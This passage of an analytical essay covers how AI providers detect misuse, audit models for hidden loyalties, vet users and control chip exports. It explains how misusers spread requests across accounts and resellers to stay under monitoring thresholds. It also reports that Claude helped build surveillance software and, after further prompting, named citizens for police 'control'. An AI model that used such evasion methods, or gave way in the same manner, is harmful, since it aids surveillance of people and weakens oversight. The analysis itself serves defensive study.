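The short list is the most useful of these for an auditor, who can ask a model the same question about each person on it and compare the answers. But each name tested adds another chance of a false positive. If a test wrongly suggested a loyalty to 1% of the names, a model with no hidden loyalty would have about a 22% chance of at least one false alarm on a list of 25, and would produce about 20 false alarms on a list of 2,000. Auditors would also still have to guess when the loyalty operates, because a list of names doesn't include that information.

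Catching the principal may be difficult even after an audit finds the loyalty. The person who benefits may not be the one who installed it, as the Grok case shows, and an enemy could plant a loyalty to discredit someone. The essay accepts that states are harder to exclude or prosecute than employees. According to the essay, it is also more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead of the others, which would leave no comparable model for cross-checking.

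Company leaders weaken several of these advantages at once. The essay notes that senior executives can reach the training systems and bypass monitoring, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes leaders of AI projects as the greatest risk. Monitoring the instructions given to AI research systems would catch a junior engineer, but an executive who controls the logs could delete the evidence or decide who reads it.

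### Auditors who depend on the developer

Every audit that found hidden objectives or sabotage relied on people who wanted the audit to succeed. Anthropic altered the models for the 2025 game, supplied the data and decided what each team could use. The auditor in the sabotage test was an Anthropic researcher who does similar work before the company releases its models. These arrangements are a sensible way to test a method, but they cannot show what would happen if the developer's leadership had installed the loyalty and wanted the audit to fail.

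Such a leader could make an outside audit more likely to fail without falsifying anything, by only letting the auditors converse with the model, as the team that failed in 2025 did, by setting a tight deadline, or by leaving out one stage of the training data. Marks told VentureBeat that a developer might one day give its model to the people best at finding hidden goals, and that their failure to find one would provide some assurance. How much assurance would depend on what the developer let them examine and whether they could publish their findings.

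Honest developers also have reasons to restrict access. A model's parameters and training data are among a company's most valuable secrets, and an auditor who leaked them could give a rival the whole model. States have refused weapons inspectors because of the same transparency–security trade-off, and a developer's refusal, like theirs, is weak evidence of having something to hide.

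## Records from deployed AI systems: what monitoring catches

Customers can misuse a model that has passed every audit, so AI companies also monitor how people use their products, and some publish accounts of what they find. Unlike experiments, these records involve people misusing models for real gains, and several of these people work for governments.

### How providers look for misuse

The simplest check is a classifier that reads each request and blocks it if the content looks dangerous. These classifiers performed well in their developers' own tests, but because they read one request at a time, they cannot detect a dangerous project whose requests each look harmless. In May 2025 Anthropic listed several further layers of protection, including offline monitoring, threat intelligence and rapid response.

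Much of this work involves linking accounts to one another. When Anthropic investigated the copying of Claude in early 2026, it compared internet addresses, payment methods, and the timing and metadata of requests. Accounts it attributed to DeepSeek had identical traffic patterns and shared payment methods. Metadata from other requests matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot, another Chinese AI company. Anthropic also compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same operators on their own platforms.

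Human investigators then decide what the links mean. A hundred accounts that share an internet address might belong to a fraud ring or a university. Investigators also follow up on tips. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to its platform to run a suspected political campaign in Kenya. Anthropic then found an account using Claude to write posts in batches of 50, made to look like spontaneous public opinion. Anthropic removed the account but still does not know who was behind it. Detection probability, as defined here, includes attribution, so this case is only a partial success.

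### Why most alarms can be false

False positives are as much of a problem when a provider looks for suspicious accounts as when it filters single requests. Suppose that 100 of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts belong to misusers. A detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It then flags 95 misusers' accounts and about 1,000 others, so fewer than 9% of the flagged accounts belong to misusers. At half an hour per account, one investigator would need almost 14 weeks of full-time work to check them all.

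Catching the last five misusers would barely change the percentage of flagged accounts that belong to misusers. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms, and nearly half of the flagged accounts would then belong to misusers. Providers can get a similar improvement by combining different kinds of evidence. If 80% of the flagged misusers share a payment card with an account the provider has already banned, and only 2% of the flagged innocent customers do, a card check would select 76 misusers and 20 innocent customers. About 79% of the selected accounts would then belong to misusers, but the check would miss 19 misusers whom the first detector found.

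The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the provider does after an alarm. A customer can rephrase a request that a classifier wrongly blocks, but a business that wrongly loses its account may have to stop work. Providers therefore have good reason to investigate before they ban anyone, and someone who is misusing the system can continue during the investigation.

### How splitting a task hides it

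Misuse is harder to detect when it is spread over many accounts. Suppose that ordinary accounts send an average of 20 data-analysis requests a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and a laboratory wants to send an extra 3,000 a day. If it adds them all to one account, that account will be 300 standard deviations above average, and any monitor would flag it. If it spreads them over 300 accounts, each will send about 30 requests a day, only one standard deviation above average. If usage follows a bell curve, about one in six ordinary accounts sends at least that many.

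A provider that can link the 300 accounts has a much better chance of detecting the misuse. It would expect them to send 6,000 requests in total, and they send 9,000. If the accounts vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is 10 × √300, or about 173, so the excess is more than 17 standard deviations. In general, spreading E extra requests evenly over n accounts raises each account's count by E/(nσ) standard deviations, where σ is the standard deviation for one account, but raises the total by E/(σ√n). Splitting the work among more accounts therefore weakens the evidence from each account much faster than the evidence from the whole group.

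The misuser can respond by hiding the group among innocent customers. If the 300 accounts belong to a reseller that has 29,700 other accounts, and the provider can link only the reseller's accounts as a whole, the same 3,000 requests leave the total less than two standard deviations above what is expected. An excess that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Activity on real accounts also rises and falls together, for example when a new model comes out, so totals vary more than this calculation assumes. Investigators need some other sign, such as thousands of prompts with nearly the same wording.

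Campaigns have differed widely in how thinly they spread their requests across accounts. According to Anthropic, Zhipu, a Chinese company known abroad as Z.ai, sent more than 3 million requests through 273 accounts in ten days, or about 1,100 per account per day. The phone maker Xiaomi sent more than 400,000 through over 1,500 accounts in 20 days, or about 13 per account per day, which an ordinary user could easily send.

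### State surveillance

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and illicit distillation. Many of the surveillance cases involved governments or their contractors, and courts in their own countries are unlikely to punish them.

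The clearest example of detection that came too late is from Mali. A consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It can produce a dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses certain surveillance records, but the consultant had Claude remove this requirement from the part of the platform that writes the dossiers. By the time Anthropic banned the account, the platform was running on local computers with a local AI model, so the ban stopped the consultant's design work but left the platform in use.

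In another case, Anthropic intervened at an earlier point in a project. In June 2026 it banned an account that was building a commercial system to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. It linked the work to a company called S2T Unlocking Cyberspace. The project was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used the system's later stages against real targets.

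Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units associated with paramilitary and domestic security agencies in Iran. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. Claude refused their explicit requests for profiles and propaganda but helped with much of the software. One tool was a browser extension that appeared to show prayer times while collecting the identities of social media users. Claude probably helped with the software partly because code that collects data can look much the same whether a business or a security service asks for it.

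Claude's refusals were also inconsistent. When a user linked to the Chinese police asked for a weekly report on suppressing dissent, Claude declined. After further prompting, it produced guidance naming ten private citizens for the authorities to "control" through measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. In a related case, Claude complied over many sessions, and no safeguard intervened. These cases cannot provide a failure rate, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones, which would seldom include a request that ended with a refusal.

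### Illicit distillation on a larger scale

The same report describes copying campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February. The table compares the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to each company in its two disclosures.

| Company | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alibaba** | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| **Moonshot** | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
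| **DeepSeek** | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| **Zhipu** | Not named | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| **Xiaomi** | Not named | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| **MiniMax** | Over 13 million | No count given |
| **SenseTime** | Not named | No count given |

The total rose from about 16 million exchanges by three companies to about 190 million by the five companies for which a count was given. Part of the rise may be due to better detection. A letter from Anthropic that Reuters saw in June attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. The later figure for Alibaba averages more than 1.6 million a day. The published totals are consistent with Alibaba expanding its campaign during the summer or with Anthropic linking more of the traffic to it.

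At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, its operators sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned the accounts, the traffic moved to a second pool of accounts. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the companies used the same resellers. An account can therefore serve several misusers at once, and banning it may not reveal which of them sent a particular request. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation first, so that it can act against the whole operation.

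Monitoring is weakest when a laboratory never has to contact the provider. SenseTime bought records of conversations that other people had with Claude through intermediaries. Most of those people presumably wanted the answers for their own work, so Anthropic could not have learned from their requests what would happen to the records. SenseTime also used Claude to write software for its copying project, which may have made the project easier to discover. A laboratory that bought the same records and wrote its own software would have left Anthropic much less evidence to find.

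Better safeguards on one model can also move misuse to another. Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up after Fable's safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. This is good evidence that Fable's safeguards affected a well-funded misuser, but much weaker evidence that they reduced the total amount of copying.

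Anthropic reports that Alibaba used the exchanges it collected to improve three versions of its Qwen model. Closing the accounts does not remove those improvements. Anthropic's research also found that distillation can produce large gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. If most of the benefit comes from the first few million exchanges, a ban after 100 million is too late to prevent it.

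### How China has replied

The Chinese government rejects the accusations. US officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, released in July 2026, and China's Commerce Ministry replied in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by the American research centre CSET. The ministry said the claims had no evidence or legal backing and amounted to a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also pointed to the very short interval between the release of American models and Chinese ones.

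In September the ministry answered the joint advisory from the three US security agencies. It called distillation a common practice and a neutral technique, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Foreign Ministry urged Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations". ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

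Some people in the industry share the ministry's view of the technique. In an interview with Chen and Zhang (2026) for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, called distillation a widely adopted way of compressing models. He spoke in June, before Anthropic named SenseTime.

Anthropic and the US agencies agree that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to false identities, stolen payment details and covert collection, so pointing out that distillation is common does not answer their objection. Anthropic reported in February that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release, so the short interval between releases is not strong evidence of independent work.

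The charge of a double standard is stronger. Fortune noted that in September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded about 500,000 books from pirate libraries to train its models. That history does not justify the fraudulent accounts, but it is harder for Anthropic to present itself as a neutral defender of intellectual property because of it.

Outsiders cannot easily check who is right about the facts because Anthropic has published totals and examples but not the account records that support its attributions. Publishing those records would expose customers' data and show future misusers which mistakes to avoid. American officials faced the same choice about whether to publish their evidence on Russia's 9M729 missile.

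### Keeping conversations long enough to compare them

A provider needs to keep requests to find a pattern across them, but many businesses have paid for zero data retention, under which the provider deletes prompts and answers as soon as it has processed them. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can later compare it with the others. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes an example in which someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another. Each question could come from an ordinary security researcher, but together they may point to a planned attack.

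Anthropic ended zero retention for its most capable models when it introduced Claude Fable 5, and since 9 June 2026 it has required business customers to let it keep their conversations with these models for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that by default no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain circumstances, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and each access is recorded in a log the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

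A 30-day limit on storage protects customers but also restricts what monitoring can find. Someone who asks one question every five weeks would never have two questions in storage at once, unless a system had flagged an earlier one.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives several reasons why businesses objected. Some handle legal advice or drug-safety reports, which are subject to strict rules about who may see them. A company that lets a new supplier store its data may also have to notify all its customers and change their contracts. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, described Anthropic as backing away from the retention requirement in September after these objections.

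Anthropic's replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, stores the conversations in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of recent traffic and sends any warnings to the customer. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, eligible organisations could use the system with Fable and Mythos models by December 2026. While the system was in development, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1, so it temporarily gave up comparing those customers' requests with one another, which it had said it needed to do.

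OpenAI had announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, two weeks earlier. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks on conversations that the customer stores, or that OpenAI stores in encrypted form while the customer holds the keys. The system covers eligible business customers but not consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

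| | 30-day retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who stores conversations** | Anthropic or a cloud provider | The customer | The customer, or OpenAI without the keys |
| **Who receives warnings** | Anthropic | The customer | The customer receives the full warning, and OpenAI receives its category and severity |
| **Who can read flagged conversations** | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares them |

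The middle column describes a customer that has chosen all of Anthropic's privacy options, each of which is optional.

### When the customer is the misuser

Warning the customer works well when someone else is misusing the customer's access. In one of the cybercrime cases in Anthropic's September report, an attacker stole an organisation's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others. The organisation would have wanted to stop this and welcomed a warning. A bank whose employee misuses a model would also want a warning, and its staff can tell better than an outsider whether a strange request was part of someone's job.

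The arrangement is much less useful when the organisation is responsible for the misuse. A surveillance company that received a warning about its own project could ignore it, or learn which requests to disguise. The organisation would also be keeping the record of its own misuse, whereas the Danish tax authority had an independent record in employers' reports. Classifiers would still block some requests as they arrived, but they miss the patterns that the stored conversations were meant to reveal.

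Anthropic's announcement does not explain what happens in this situation. The risk may be modest at first, because Anthropic decides which organisations are eligible and designed the system with large, closely regulated companies. The consultant in Mali, an individual subscriber, would have been unlikely to qualify. The risk would grow if Anthropic offered the same terms to smaller companies or government agencies.

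OpenAI keeps more power to respond. It learns the category and severity of each warning and can restrict an account on that basis. Its developer documentation also describes Safety Retention, which lets OpenAI end zero retention for a particular customer on particular models if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read conversations that a classifier has flagged.

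OpenAI must tell the customer in writing before it does this. Advance notice protects honest businesses from secret inspection, but it also gives a misuser time to move to another provider. The customer may still control the older conversations, which an investigator would most want to see. With only a category and a severity level to go on, OpenAI has to choose between banning a customer on little evidence and warning them in order to collect more.

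In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that encryption and secure hardware can support strong safety checks without routine human access to customers' data. Tetali says the remaining difficulties include handling appeals, incidents and software updates, and deciding whom each party must trust.

### Misuse that providers never see

Careless misusers are easier to notice, so providers' records probably overrepresent them. Anthropic traced Moonshot partly through data that matched the profiles of its staff, which a more careful laboratory would have hidden. A type of misuse that is missing from the records may therefore still be happening. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none of the cases in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos models. Those models' stronger safeguards may have kept misusers away, but some misuse may also have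 gone unnoticed.

Companies could estimate some of what they miss by comparing their lists of the groups they have caught. Suppose two providers serve the same population of misuser groups. One finds 60 groups, the other finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second provider found half the groups that the first knew about, so it has probably found about half of all the groups, which implies a total of 100. The two providers together found 80, so about 20 remain hidden. This works only if the searches are independent. In practice companies share tips, and a skilled misuser can evade both providers. Both problems would make the estimate too low.

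No comparison of this kind covers models that people run on their own computers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use it without a provider watching. So can a laboratory that has copied another company's model, and the original model's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. Anthropic found in its own research that a model distilled from a leading one can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied conversations contain little about those subjects.

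A provider also has little reason to look for misuse by its own leadership or to publish what it finds. The September report is a company's account of its customers, so it covers outsiders. Such records therefore provide almost no evidence about misuse by powerful insiders.

Anthropic accidentally got a brief view of misuse on a competitor's service. Moonshot had been secretly forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as those of its own model, Kimi. One customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese army, uploaded surveillance data about a single person, taken from an archive covering hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. If Moonshot had used its own model to answer, Anthropic would not have seen the request.

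## Records of access controls: restricted models, identity checks and chip exports

Access control screens people before they can send a request, while monitoring can catch them only afterwards, so access control is most valuable where detection is weak. Suppose that 100 people want to misuse a model and an identity check turns half of them away. If monitoring stops 90% of those who get in, the check reduces the number who succeed from ten to five. If monitoring stops only 10%, the check reduces it from 90 to 45, and so prevents nine times as much misuse. This assumes that the people turned away would have been as hard to catch as the rest. In practice they may be the careless ones, whom monitoring would often have caught anyway.

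Identity checks can also improve detection. The earlier estimate of a 28% detection probability was based on the assumption that investigators identify the culprit in 70% of the cases they notice. If verified identities raised that share to 95%, the detection probability would rise to 38%.

### The same question from different people

A filter has to judge a request by its content, which often reveals little about its purpose. *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay from AI Snake Oil, gives the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may only mention an urgent deadline, and the model that writes it is not given the attachment, so the model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. The essay concludes that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, for example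 in email scanners. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to blanket rules of this kind and argues that some safeguards belong in the model. The original essay accepts that models should refuse to produce a few kinds of content whoever asks, so the two disagree less than their titles suggest.

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes giving the safety system the information it lacks. The paper's example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Both a vaccine researcher and someone trying to modify a virus to escape immunity need the answer. A model that always refuses fails the researcher, but one that always answers lets an attacker split a forbidden project into innocent-looking questions like this one.

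Under the proposal, experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories, and the provider would decide what proof of identity or training each category requires. In biology, basic knowledge might stay open to everyone, while gene-editing protocols would require an identity check and details of viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. The system would classify each answer as the model produced it, then check whether the user had the right credentials. Commercial identity checks cost less than $2 per user. Wybitul estimates that only 0.85% of requests would be affected even if a provider required verification for every question about pathogens.

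Verification is easiest to justify for requests that a provider already refuses, because honest users lose nothing when they can either accept the refusal or prove who they are. It is harder to justify for questions that a model now answers freely, because every check inconveniences honest users.

A credential is also weak evidence of its holder's purpose. A biosafety certificate shows that someone can handle a pathogen safely, and many of the weapons scientists at Biopreparat would presumably have qualified for one. Anthropic described two researchers in state-supported programmes who used Claude in work on toxins that could lead to painkillers or to weapons. Its filters let most of this work through by design, because they target known biological weapons that novices might try to make. Anthropic concluded that filters alone cannot prevent the harm while permitting the benefits, and that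 it should offer its most advanced biological abilities only to trusted users. It would then need evidence about the institution as well as the person to decide whom to trust.

### The tiers in use in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now both sell different levels of access to the same models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has added safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, but only vetted security teams and life scientists can use Mythos. OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity users, Daybreak, has two levels, Blue and Red.

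| Level of access | Who can use it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | The public | The model with added safeguards |
| **Claude Mythos 5.2** | Vetted organisations | The same model with fewer restrictions on security and biology work |
| **OpenAI standard access** | Ordinary customers | GPT-6.2 Astra and other models with standard safeguards |
| **Daybreak Blue** | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some models, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra |
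| **Daybreak Red** | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to specialised cyber models |

OpenAI requires individuals who apply for Blue to be adults with a paid plan, verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Organisations that want GPT-6 Cyber, its newest specialised cyber model, need a separate approval in addition to Red. Approved users still get standard safeguards unless they switch Daybreak on.

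The biggest change is between Blue and Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports a test of advanced requests, such as combining several software flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model, answered 95% of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol answered 2% in the version Blue users receive and 1.5% with standard safeguards. An attacker who got a Blue account under a false name would therefore get very little help with the most dangerous work.

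Because the public and restricted versions share a model, anyone who gets past the public version's safeguards gets much of what vetting is meant to protect. Wybitul notes that training a separate model without the dangerous knowledge would be safer, but considers it impractical to maintain dozens of versions. Both companies therefore rely on filters and refusals as well as identity checks. OpenAI reports that in tests using cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone making ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors conversations and makes the model refuse more kinds of requests from accounts it considers high-risk.

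### What the restrictions hold back

In November 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. The test took place on a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which testers can stage attacks. This new range, Zero Energy, had no weakness that its designers knew of, whereas earlier AISI ranges contained one for the model to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a company network with a security design that experts had reviewed.

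GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168 in model usage. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range. The models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

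Twelve successes in 12 runs are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, and all the runs attacked the same network. Nobody was defending that network, whereas a well-staffed company might have noticed the intrusion and cut it off. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) points out that the results also do not show what the models would do with their safeguards on. The test measures the ability that the safeguards restrict, but not how well they restrict it.

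AISI said the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI gives this rating to models that can, without human help, either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. Almost anyone can afford an attack that costs a few hundred dollars, so the risk depends heavily on who can use such a model without its safeguards.

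### Prevention and displacement

The best available evidence that restricted access works comes from Anthropic's record of illicit distillation. Every campaign Anthropic detected between February and September 2026 targeted publicly available models. It saw no attempts against Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview.

Restricted access probably explains much of this. Copying campaigns need many accounts, and Moonshot's used 5,380 fraudulent ones in a single operation. Anyone can open an account to use a public model, but thousands of unknown applicants would stand out in a programme with a few hundred approved organisations. The absence of reported attempts is still limited evidence, because Anthropic can report only those it noticed. The laboratories also had less reason to try for Mythos, since they were already getting valuable material from Anthropic's public Opus models.

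A drop in attempts against one model can also overstate a safeguard's benefit, because misusers may switch to another model instead of stopping, as Zhipu did when Fable's safeguards degraded its results.

Suppose that laboratories make 100 attempts to copy a model and a new safeguard blocks 90 of them. Sixty of the blocked attempts move to a weaker model, where each is worth 60% as much to the laboratories. Their total benefit is then equal to that of 10 + 60 × 0.6 = 46 attempts on the original model. Misuse of the original model falls by 90%, but the total benefit to the laboratories falls by only 54%. In general, the benefit falls by b(1 − dw), where b is the share of attempts blocked, d is the share of blocked attempts that move elsewhere, and w is the value of an attempt on the alternative model as a fraction of its value on the original. Nobody has published enough data to calculate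 this for Zhipu.

Displacement does less damage when the alternative is much less capable. In May 2026 Anthropic discovered a researcher outside the United States using Claude for bird flu work that included plans to introduce mutations linked to airborne spread. Anthropic's filters block such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which are among its weakest. Anthropic judged that they gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, far less than a stronger model could have given.

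If a decisive advantage depends on an ability that only the best model has, moving misusers to a weaker model may be enough to keep them from gaining that advantage. This protection lasts only until a less guarded model has the same ability.

### Stolen keys, false identities and resellers

An account's registered owner may not be the person using it. Alibaba's operators used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and internet connections that appeared to come from private homes. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax. The service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax. A provider that checked the shell company's papers might have found nothing wrong.

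Identity checks also miss people who use a model through a reseller. Anthropic found an account that a reseller was sharing among more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them spent about an hour using Claude Opus 5 to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, at a state-linked laboratory. The proposed research aimed to weaken the virus, so the filters did not block it. Verifying the account would have identified the reseller but not this customer.

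Anthropic can demand identification when an account shows signs of resale or of use from a country it does not serve, and it bans accounts that fail the check. Because it does not check every customer, most honest customers are spared the trouble, but a misuser who avoids suspicion may be too. Even a universal check might deter only small operations. If a convincing false identity cost $50, false identities for a network of 5,000 accounts would cost $250,000, which a large technology company could easily afford.

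Stricter checks on the restricted tiers block some of these routes. A stolen password does not give access to an individual Daybreak account, because the owner must sign in with a security key or another registered device. OpenAI also forbids Daybreak users from reselling access and requires organisations using GPT-6 Cyber through its programming interface to connect from approved internet addresses.

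Each additional approved organisation nevertheless gives an attacker another target. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone steals or misuses a given organisation's access. The chance of at least one such incident in a year is then about 18% with 200 organisations and about 86% with 2,000. Anthropic had extended Mythos Preview to more than 200 companies and governments by June 2026, and OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces.

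OpenAI also lets partners such as IBM and Cisco build its cyber models into services for their own clients. OpenAI says the partner keeps control of the model and that safeguards can include identity checks, logging and limits on what the partner may test. But a dishonest client would have to persuade only the partner that they had the right to attack a system. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* quotes OpenAI as accepting that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks, but arguing that defenders need them.

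### Chip export controls

Governments began restricting access to AI chips before companies began vetting users of their strongest models. In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, the leading manufacturer, responded with slightly weaker versions that fell outside the limits, and the government tightened the rules a year later. The 2022 rules also left Chinese companies free to rent controlled chips in data centres abroad. Both practices were legal, which shows how much an access control depends on exactly what it forbids.

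Chip smugglers use much the same methods as resellers of AI models, including shell companies, false paperwork and buyers in third countries. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand controlled AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders can see little of the trade.

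Prosecutions reveal only a small part of chip smuggling. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Members of the network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. At $30,000 per chip, the case involved roughly 5,300 chips, or about 4% of the median estimate of chips smuggled in 2024.

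Judging whether the controls worked requires knowing how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without them, as well as how many were smuggled. If 140,000 chips were smuggled, the controls would have mostly failed if the companies would otherwise have bought 200,000, but would have kept out the great majority if the companies would have bought two million. Smuggled chips also tend to cost more and come without the manufacturer's support, so the controls can slow buyers down even when they don't stop them.

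What counts as forbidden use can also change. On the day the Justice Department announced the smuggling case, which involved H200 chips, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell H200s to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government.

### How long restricted access can last

Access controls on the best models lose much of their value once someone releases an equally capable open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models in mid-2026 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

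The leading open-weight model, GLM-5.2, came from Zhipu. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, it matched closed models that were four months older. On long simulated attacks, it matched a closed model that was almost seven months older, though AISI considers this comparison weaker because it used fewer tests. Safeguards barely affected the results. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but answered when asked again a few times.

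Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind closed ones, an open-weight model with similar cyber abilities would appear between about March and June 2027. AISI warns against such extrapolation because its data do not show whether open-weight models will match the unusually large advances that closed models made from April 2026. The gap could therefore be longer, or it could be shorter if illicit distillation helps the developers of open-weight models. Zhipu tried to copy the cyber abilities of American models shortly before releasing GLM-5.3, so protecting a closed model poorly may lead to an earlier open-weight equivalent, which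 would make restricting the closed model pointless.

Restricting a model therefore helps mainly by giving defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tools. The delay helps little if an organisation cannot get access to the model or cannot act on what it finds.

### Who gets left out

In June 2026 the US government briefly applied export controls to two Anthropic models: Fable 5, which had just been released to the public, and Mythos 5, which had been released to a small group. Officials worried about Chinese access to Mythos. Amazon had also reported a jailbreak that made Fable write "proofs of concept", short programs that demonstrate how to exploit a flaw. Defenders write them to confirm that a flaw is real and to test a repair. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and had seen Amazon's findings, said that any fix for the jailbreak would make Fable less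 useful for defence. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision.

The signatories use these tools and had an interest in keeping them, but their objection fairly describes low distinguishability. The same program can help one person repair a flaw and another exploit it. Later that month the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of organisations that officials had approved.

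Safeguards can exclude honest users without any government order. When Fable 5 detects certain high-risk questions about security or biology, it passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An Anthropic manager acknowledged that the company's cautious settings at launch would divert some legitimate security work.

Bans based on location are even cruder. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Wybitul recognises a similar problem with certificates, which are not available in every country, and suggests that providers approve researchers individually where there are none. He also warns that linking verified identities to requests creates a risk of surveillance. A leaked record would show which scientists had asked about which pathogens, and a hostile government could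 use it to find scientists to recruit or threaten.

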